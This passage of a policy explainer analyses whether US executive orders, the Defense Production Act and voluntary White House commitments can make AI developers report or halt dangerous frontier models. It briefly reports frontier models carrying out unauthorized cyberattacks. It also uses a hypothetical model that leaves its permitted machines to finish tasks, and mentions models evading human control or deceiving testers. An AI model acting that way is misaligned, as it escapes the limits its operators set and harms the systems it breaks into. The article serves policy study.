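# When a developer finds its AI model unsafe: what US executive orders and voluntary commitments require

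## What would it take to oblige a developer to stop?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence test their models before selling them, and the results are sometimes alarming. In the United States, two presidents have issued executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies, about what developers should share with the government. Several companies have also made public voluntary commitments at the White House about how they will handle the risks, but no statute obliges them to make or keep these commitments. The orders and commitments mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though each document defines that group differently.

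Reporting a danger and stopping because of it are separate duties, and a law can require either one without the other. A disclosure duty requires a developer to tell an agency or the public what it knows about its model. A duty to halt requires the developer to stop, delay or change a release, or some other use of the model, once a stated danger comes to light. Perhaps no company would report a dangerous model to the government and then release it anyway, but whether it is allowed to depends on what the legal texts require and who can enforce them.

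### How a developer finds a model unsafe

Many findings begin with a capability test, in which staff give the model a set of tasks, such as a hundred programs with known security flaws, and count how many it breaks into. Others come from red-teaming, in which testers try to talk the model past its safeguards, or build a situation in which it might misbehave and watch whether it does. Staff also discover problems without a test, when they notice in the logs that the model did something nobody asked for during training or while the company's own engineers were using it. For example, frontier models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

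Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gives a fair idea of what testers look for. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) lists red-team results that companies had to report. These included whether a model could make it easier for non-state actors to develop or use biological weapons, and whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and write exploits, the code used to attack them. The list also covered the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model might replicate itself or spread.

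These tests produce a score or a transcript, and somebody has to decide which results count as unsafe. Suppose the model breaks into 40 of the hundred programs. The same ability could help a defender patch those programs or help a thief exploit them. Whether 40 is unsafe depends on a threshold, so it matters a good deal who sets the threshold and what it measures.

The developer often sets the threshold in a safety framework, its own published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. The government can also set one. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified threshold of cyber capability. The 2023 order relied at first on a cruder measure. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the reporting rules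 applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Officials can check a number like that fairly easily, but it measures the size of the training run, so the rules can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

Safeguards further complicate the judgement of whether a model is dangerous, as when it can write exploits but the developer has trained it to refuse. The 2023 order treated such a model as dangerous, because a model met its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse of its unsafe capabilities. A company working from its own framework may instead decide that good enough safeguards make a model with a dangerous capability fit for release. A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, though developers do sometimes decide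 against release. Anthropic refused to release its Mythos model to the public because of its ability to expose vulnerabilities in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals, according to The Straits Times' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

### A developer ten days from launch

Imagine a developer that plans to launch a frontier model in ten days. Its internal tests show that the model, when told to stay within one set of files and machines, goes outside them if that helps it finish a task. The tests also show that the model can find and exploit software flaws. Either result would be worrying alone. Together they show that the model can break into other computers and does not reliably stay within the limits its operators set. What must the company do about these results?

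A rule may cover only half of this finding. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 concerns cyber capability, so the model's skill at exploiting flaws would count towards it but its disregard for limits would not. The 2023 definition covered both powerful offensive cyber operations and the evasion of human control, but it covered evasion only "through means of deception or obfuscation", so a model that openly disregarded its limits might not have met that part. The closest match to the finding is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary commitment that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. As quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies undertook to have controls meant to ensure that their models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways.

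Another difficulty is deciding which activities the developer must stop. A rule that covered only release to outsiders would let a developer cancel the launch and keep training, testing and running the model internally. Internal use carries risks too, because a model running on machines connected to the internet could break into someone else's system well before launch.

Companies often release a model in stages, first to a few chosen partners and later to the public. The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for pre-release access, in which government evaluators can test a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The Straits Times described this as access before *public* release, which comes later in a staged launch. If the imagined developer's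 launch is the public one, its partners may have had the model for weeks, and the period for early government access has passed.

### What each legal instrument can demand

A statute is the most powerful instrument available. Within the limits of the Constitution, Congress can forbid companies to release a certain kind of model, give an agency the power to inspect it, and punish violations with fines or prison terms. Agency rules also bind private companies, but only within the authority a statute gives the agency, so an agency could order a halt only if existing law gave it that power. It would usually also have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act and how courts review their actions.

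*Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service primer for Congress (Richards, 2021), explains that an executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. Orders are usually addressed to the government itself. The primer quotes a 1957 House committee, which wrote that they usually affect private individuals "only indirectly".

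The 2023 order worked indirectly. Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies, citing a statute, the Defense Production Act, as the authority. Without a statute behind it, the instruction would have bound the Secretary but nobody in the private sector. Whether a president could use an existing statute to force a halt is a harder question, and the answer depends on the statute.

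An order is also easy to undo. A later president can generally revoke it, as Richards noted, and Congress can cancel the effect of an order that rests on power it delegated. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it, along with dozens of other orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which he signed on the day he took office. A statute is harder to undo because a new president cannot repeal it without Congress.

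A contract binds a company because the company agreed to it. A government department could buy access to a model on condition that the seller suspends it if tests reveal a specified danger, and a seller that then refused to suspend it would be in breach. But the duty covers only what the contract says, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sign. Testing agreements have had similar limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described arrangements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release. These arrangements did not include every frontier company, and they concerned access, which does not by itself give an evaluator the power to keep a model off the market.

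A company that makes a voluntary commitment decides what to promise and, for the most part, what happens if it falls short. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord is not a law and sets up no common government-appointed auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". That is a little harsh, since the companies did promise outside audits and oversight by a board committee. In early December they also agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Reputation, customers and the fear of regulation may well make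 the companies meet these dates. But a company that misses one breaks no statute, although the law on deceptive statements might apply to a broken public promise.

### The five parts of a duty to halt

An instrument's form determines whether it can bind a company, but its content determines whether the company must stop. An enforceable duty to halt has five parts, and a disclosure duty has only three of them.

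| Part | Duty to halt | Disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A stated test result or incident | A result or incident, or simply the training of a large enough model |
| Required act | Stop, delay or change the release or use | No change to the release or use; the company only has to report |
| Someone able to verify | An outsider who can check the finding and check that the company has stopped | An outsider who can check that the report is true and complete |
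| Someone able to order the act | An official or court with power to tell the company to stop | Nobody |
| Penalty | For carrying on | For silence or a false report |

The imagined developer shows why a duty to halt needs all of these elements. Without a stated trigger, its managers can conclude that the results are bad but not bad enough. Without a required act, they can agree that the trigger has fired, add a warning to the documentation and launch on time. If nobody outside can verify anything, the decision is left to staff who may have spent a year working towards the launch. And if breaking the rule carries no penalty, the managers have only their conscience and reputation to weigh against the revenue.

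To prevent harm, someone must also have the power to order a developer to delay a release, and the developer must obey while any dispute continues. Congress could instead prohibit the release of models that fail a certain test and leave prosecutors to pursue offenders afterwards. That would be a legal duty, and fear of the penalty might be enough to deter developers. But a company that honestly disputes the test result ten days before launch could release the model first and argue later, and a fine two years later would not undo the release of a model that thousands of people have already used.

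A disclosure duty needs no such person. Under the reporting requirement in the 2023 order, once a model passed the computing threshold, its developer had to send the government its red-team results and describe any measures it had taken to meet safety objectives. The requirement didn't oblige the developer to stop, or to do anything else, if the results were alarming. A company could report truthfully and in full that its model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, then release it the next day without breaching the requirement.

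Disclosure may still lead to a halt if an official who reads the report has a separate power to require one. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Trump administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409 does not provide such a power. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order's provisions on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

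Proposals before Congress in late 2026 divide in the same way. The leading ideas that AP listed include mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation, which would strengthen disclosure and verification. Some lawmakers also want certain companies to keep a "kill switch", which would preserve a company's ability to stop its systems without specifying when it must do so. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, goes further with a roadmap that calls for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that the group thinks the government lacks that authority, but it doesn't establish what existing statutes allow.

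### The main federal measures by date

- 21 July 2023: seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise to test models before release.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, under which developers of the largest models must report training activity and red-team results.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 by signing Executive Order 14148.
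- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary framework of pre-release access to covered frontier models.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

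## What did the 2023 order compel?

Executive Order 14110 compelled a few companies to report to the government on their largest models. It did not compel them to make a model safer or withhold one from release. In section 4.2, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring the reports.

The order's opening principles, as printed in the Federal Register, call for ways to find and reduce the risks of AI systems "before they are put to use". Biden directed federal agencies, not developers, to follow these principles, so a developer could ignore them without breaching the order.

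### Who had to report

A company had to report if it was developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that it intended to, so the requirement could apply before it had trained anything. The order defined such a model as a general-purpose one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were hacking, evading human control, and making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

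A company can hardly know whether a model fits that description until after training and testing it. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions under which companies must report, and set temporary thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to tell the government that each cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had, whether or not they trained models themselves. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data center, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

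Section 4.2 comes closest to a ban in its provisions on foreign customers, which relied on a separate statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have to cut off foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information, but even this threat was a way to get reports.

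### How a training run compares with the threshold

A cluster just large enough to be reported under the order, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long, so assuming it averages 40 percent, the run would take about 29 days. At that rate, a model trained mainly on biological sequences would cross its lower threshold in about 40 minutes.

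Engineers commonly estimate the computation in a training run as six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). By that estimate, training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the 10^26 threshold. The model would meet the size requirement in the order's definition and might be dangerous, but its developer would not have to report it under the temporary rule. A model trained on the same text would need about 1.7 trillion parameters to reach the threshold.

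The threshold was still high a year later. In a proposed rule published in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters. Officials evidently had the next generation of models in mind, which is sensible for a rule meant to give early warning, but the reporting duty might have covered hardly any companies at first.

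BIS's proposed rule also specifies how to count operations, treating a multiplication followed by an addition as two. A company that counted the pair as one would halve its total, and a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would fall below the reporting threshold.

### What a report had to contain

A developer had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work from intruders. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it guarded them. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The developer also had to hand over its red-team results and describe its safety measures.

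The order's wording on red-teaming left two gaps. First, until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on testing, a company had to report the results of any relevant red-teaming "that the company has conducted", but it did not have to conduct any. Seven companies had promised in July 2023 to test before release, but the order did not make that promise binding. Second, a company had to describe "any" measures it had taken in response, so one that had taken none could truthfully report that.

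NIST's guidance was not due until late July 2024, six months after reporting began. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had agreed on categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. One developer might spend a month trying to get biological weapons advice out of its model and another only an afternoon, and both could report that they had found nothing.

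Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release to the public, and that companies "need to meet that bar". But Section 4.2 did not set a score that a model had to reach, or make any official responsible for deciding whether a model was safe enough to release.

### The power to ask questions

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps presidents ensure American industry can supply the country's defense, to require the reports. Section 705, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president demand information and reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress specified that this power includes collecting information for studies of whether industry can support the national defense. Presidents had delegated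 the power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and BIS already used it to survey other industries.

Before using this power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no other responsible agency already holds adequate data.

Anyone criminally convicted of willfully failing to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, though an executive might take the prison term more seriously. The government can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and the court can then punish continued refusal as contempt.

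BIS argued that the power to study the defense industry extends to safety tests on commercial chatbots. It wrote in the Federal Register that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. A model that behaves unpredictably could cause fatal accidents in military use, and one that an enemy can disable would be useless in a war. Test results therefore help show whether industry can supply what the country needs. BIS added that adversaries and terrorists might also use the models, so the government had to know about dangerous capabilities to prepare for them.

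The argument from reliability is fairly strong, because an air force that wants to put a model in an aircraft has good reason to ask how often the model fails. The argument from misuse is weaker, because a study of what industry can supply is different from a study of what a criminal could do with its products. A terrorist could misuse fertilizer or a hobby drone, and on this reasoning a president could demand safety tests from the makers of both. The government's best reply is that the Act counts homeland security as part of national defense and lets the president decide what information is "necessary or appropriate". That wording is broad, and a court might well have accepted the reply, but Trump's revocation of the order left little for a court to decide.

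Winning this argument would have got the government its reports, but not the power to stop a release.

### Could the Act have stopped a release?

Section 706 of the Act allows the president to ask a court for an injunction, but only to prevent or end a violation of the Act. A court could therefore order a developer to send in red-team results it had withheld. Releasing the model after sending in the results would not violate the Act, so the president could not use Section 706 to stop the release.

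Title I lets a president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If the Pentagon placed a priority order that left a developer without enough computing capacity to serve the public, the developer would have to delay its launch. Title I also covers the allocation of materials, services and facilities. An administration determined to block a release would probably try the allocation power first, because controlling where something may go comes close to prohibiting it from going elsewhere.

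Both routes have serious problems. According to the Congressional Research Service, a president has to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot be met without significant disruption to the civilian market. Computing power might qualify, but a finished model is hard to call scarce, because its developer can easily copy it. The findings also make sense only if the government wants the material for itself. A president who bought up a developer's computers merely to keep a dangerous model from the public would be using a supply law as a pretext. Buying up the computers would also fail to stop a developer from publishing its model's weights for anyone to download, since that takes very little computing power.

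If the courts did accept such an order, the maximum penalty for defying it would be the same as for withholding a report. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* provision for Title I sets that maximum at a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies. A president might use it to pay for better safeguards, but it contains no power to forbid a sale. The original Act included a stronger power, to requisition property, which might have let a president take control of a dangerous model if the defense case was good enough. Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes.

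So the Act gave the government no straightforward way to order a halt, and the remaining arguments that it could do so depend on an expansive reading of Title I. Congress may rule out those arguments too. In April 2026, the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

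The Act is also temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to 30 September 2026. A draft clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap spending act on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The power to demand information should outlast the rest, because section 705 is written to continue for two years after the Act expires.

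### What happened in practice

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. The companies seem to have cooperated. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that Commerce had collected initial responses from major developers and computing providers by the time of the proposed rule that September.

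The proposed rule would have replaced the single survey with quarterly reporting. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one in the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have another 14 days to complete any incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that dropped below the threshold would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which would be about 333 hours each for 15 companies. Biological models were to have a separate survey.

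This timetable suits an industry survey much better than a safety check. If the imagined developer notified BIS on 15 April and received questions the same day, its answers would be due on 15 May. If the alarming results then arrived on 20 April, ten days before launch, the company could meet every deadline in the rule while waiting until 15 May to send them in, two weeks after the model's public release on 30 April.

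BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. In mid-November, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarized a version of the rule that was still not final (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). On 20 January 2025, 360 days after the survey went out, Trump revoked the order on which the proposal rested. There is no sign that BIS completed the rule afterwards, though it is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew it. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so another president could order a similar survey as long as section 705 remains in force.

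It is unclear whether reporting changed what companies did. Neither BIS's account of the survey in its proposed rule nor the Congressional Research Service's later comparison of the 2023 and 2026 orders records a penalty, or a release that a company delayed or altered because of a report. A criminal conviction would have gone through a court and probably become public. A changed release is harder to rule out, because the survey answers were confidential and a company that fixed a problem to avoid awkward questions from BIS would have had no reason to announce it.

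### What an official could do with an alarming result

Suppose the developer had reported at once, and an official at BIS read the results a week before the launch. The official could use Section 705 to demand the underlying test records, an inspection of the company's premises or sworn testimony from the engineers who ran the tests. Each of these would help the government understand the danger, but the company could keep preparing to launch in the meantime.

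The proposed rule describes how the government expected to use such information. The government could decide which models were reliable and secure enough for defense suppliers to use. It could also invest in defenses, for instance by paying for tools that find and fix the flaws the model exploits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wrote in the Federal Register that the information would help the government "ensure that adequate safeguards are in place" against theft or misuse. This is the closest BIS came to claiming authority over the models themselves, but the proposed rule contains no procedure for requiring a safeguard. In announcing the rule, BIS called the reports vital for ensuring that models meet "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the rule sets standards only for reporting.

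The official could still ask the company to wait. A developer that sells to the government, or hopes to, might agree. BIS could presumably also alert another department with stronger powers, since it conducts many of its surveys at the request of departments such as Defense and Homeland Security.

Warning the public would be more difficult. BIS had said it would treat all the information as confidential, and section 705 forbids officials to disclose confidential information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. The maximum penalty would be the same for an official who willfully leaked the test results as for a company executive who willfully withheld them.

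## What does the June 2026 order ask for?

Executive Order 14409 asks less of developers than Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to answer questions about their largest models. In section 3 of the new order, Trump told his officials to design a process through which companies could voluntarily show the government their models.

### The benchmark and the offer

Section 3 required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to set up the process within 60 days, by 1 August 2026. They had to consult the White House and NIST, among others.

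Clause (a) directs them to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before deciding what result makes a model a covered frontier model. Under the 2023 order, a developer could work out from its own records whether it had passed 10^26 operations, which it cannot do with a classified threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask.

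Under clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Officials "shall" design this framework, which developers "would be able to" use.

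The 30 days of access are for covered models, but the government can hardly tell whether an unreleased model is covered without testing it. A developer would presumably have to give the government some access first, and the order doesn't specify how much or for how long.

### When the 30 days begin

The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, although many reports, including Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, counted them from public release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, follows the order's text and describes a preview for the government before any other trusted partner.

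Suppose a developer plans to give its model to a group of banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 2 August, 30 days before the banks' access and 60 days before the public launch. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch instead, the government's access would begin on 1 September, the same day as the banks'. If the evaluators then found a flaw in the first week, the banks would already have the flawed model.

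Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would be within the order's terms. The developer chooses the release date, and nothing in the order lets evaluators postpone it if they need more time. If the launch the imagined developer plans in ten days is a release to its partners, it can offer at most ten days.

### What follows an alarming result

Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that gives expert help with growing a dangerous virus, or that deceives its testers, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. This scope is narrower than that of the 2023 order, and the Congressional Research Service sees it as part of a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security.

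Suppose a developer does everything the order invites it to do, and the government's testers find that its model can break into 90 of a hundred programs. The order doesn't direct the developer to fix or delay the model, and it doesn't assign any official to ask for either. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that deals with crimes after they happen.

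The order does plan for dangerous hacking skills by giving them to defenders first, so a high score on the benchmark is partly a reason to give more people access to the model. The trusted partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates the patches.

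This plan is sensible for a model that is good at hacking and does what its operators tell it, but not for the imagined developer's model. A small hospital that used that model to look for security holes in its network would be taking on a new risk.

The government could at least decline to use the model. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A model that does not stay within its limits should fail that standard. But the standard applies only to systems those agencies adopt, so the developer could still sell the model to anyone else.

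### What section 3(c) rules out, and what it leaves alone

Under section 3(c), officials cannot cite section 3 as authority to require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The clause does not forbid them to use other authority, and under section 5(a) nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". If a statute let an agency block a release on 1 June 2026, the agency could still do so after Trump signed the order on 2 June.

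Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). That is a fair political criticism, since a company reading the order would hardly have expected them, but it is doubtful as a legal claim because Commerce was using a power that did not come from the order.

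Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, its officials "or any other person". A developer could not sue under the order if the NSA put its model on the wrong side of the threshold, nor could a hospital if a model the NSA had never tested broke into its records. "Any other person" includes developers, so nobody could use the order to sue one for refusing access. Anyone could still sue under another law that applied. A developer worried about leaks would need a separate agreement or statute to enforce the order's language on confidentiality.

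### The draft that Trump would not sign

The May draft, which Trump nearly signed, had a longer window than the June order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes the draft as offering access for "up to 90 days" before release to other trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had earlier reported "at least" 90 days before public release, which would have been a much heavier request, but the quoted text is the better evidence.

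The White House had arranged a signing ceremony with AI executives for 21 May. Some executives were already on their way when Trump called it off, The Decoder reported, citing the Washington Post. He told reporters that he disliked certain aspects of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He also feared that the order "could have been a blocker", according to The Washington Times (2026).

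Accounts differ on who talked Trump out of signing the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks hated the order, and that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke to Trump between the Wednesday night and the Thursday morning. One of its sources dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". According to The Standard, Musk replied that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's call. Semafor reported that the order's opponents had found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. The accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, and both denials come from interested parties, so it is hard to know how much each man contributed.

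The main objection was that government review would slow development. Some people in the industry had narrower worries. One source told Axios it was unclear why the Treasury should lead the work on security flaws when CISA and NIST had the experience. The source also wondered whether sharing a model with the US government for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

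Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting system, according to Fortune (2026). The Standard, citing The Information and other media, reported that tech companies had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

Trump signed the final order twelve days after cancelling the ceremony. Lennett describes it as nearly identical to the May draft, apart from a shorter window for evaluators to examine a model. The Treasury kept its role, and both versions contain the same disclaimer about licensing. The May draft would have given evaluators three times as long to examine a model, which could have been useful, but no more power to stop its release.

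### The case for a voluntary framework

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the voluntary form at a cybersecurity conference in August. He said a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through rulemaking, as quoted in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He wanted a flexible structure that encouraged industry and government to share information.

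His point about speed is a good reason not to write a hacking score into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out any power to halt a release. Trump's order tells officials to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, which lets them revise the tests as models improve. Congress could give an official the same freedom to revise the tests, along with the power to act on the results.

The better argument for a voluntary system is that it encourages companies to share information. Companies that expect help from the government may hand over more than a law would require, including versions of a model without its safeguards. A company that expects a ban has reason to hand over as little as it can, or to avoid running tests that might produce a bad result. But a voluntary system works best on the companies that worry least about what the tests will find. The Congressional Research Service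 warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", Lennett reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and feared that open-ended orders would give officials more ways to control how companies develop and use AI.

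### What is known about the unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* reports that officials went through the framework at the White House on 4 August with staff from those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Forlini adds that Microsoft and some smaller companies attended.

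The public has not seen the framework. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, though it doesn't require officials to publish the framework either. The official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone, which hardly justifies withholding it. There is a fair case for keeping the threshold secret, since a developer that knew the benchmark's questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know which officials review a model or what they do if they are alarmed.

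Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", according to Forlini. A Semafor columnist argued, more charitably, that the tests are still so immature that there is little to hide.

The best account of the framework's contents is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on several people briefed on the 4 August meeting. The framework reportedly defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which would take the framework beyond the order's cyber threshold. However, a week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) still described it as a way to test cybersecurity capabilities. A mix of officials will carry out the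 reviews, with no single agency in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly final models rather than early versions.

During the 30 days, the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), "employees" seems to mean the company's own staff. If so, a developer that volunteered its model would have to cut back its internal use for up to a month, which would be the closest thing to a halt in the framework. But the sentence may refer to government employees. The order mentions security and "insider-risk" rules only as conditions on the government's access, where they would protect the developer's model from leaks.

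It is also unclear which companies have signed up. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology noted that the White House had not announced any agreements. Some companies were already sharing models. According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July, before the framework was finished, that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release.

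Little seems to have changed since August. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said outsiders did not know which models it covers or who may read it. Officials and companies discussed the Accord at a meeting on 3 December, and CNA's report of that meeting does not mention the June framework.

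### Are open models really excluded?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it without the developer's help. The order has no exception for such models, since section 3(a) refers simply to "AI models". The exception comes from the framework, and the evidence for it is good but indirect. Axios, CNA, Bloomberg (in a report carried by The Straits Times) and CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) all attributed it to unnamed people familiar with the discussions. *Open vs. closed* added that the exception holds "at least for now". Axios also reported that the framework rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release.

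This leaves out open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards. If a company finds a serious flaw in a closed model after launch, it can still switch the model off or add a safeguard.

There are practical reasons for excluding open models. Many of the best come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which would be unlikely to send their models to the NSA a month before release. Asking only American developers of open models to do so could put them at a disadvantage. Yet the exclusion might also hurt them. Nolan found that some feared customers would turn to closed models that looked "government-approved". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that some experts worry the framework could give Chinese competitors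 an edge. The exclusion was also a setback for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times.

### The testing agreements with CAISI

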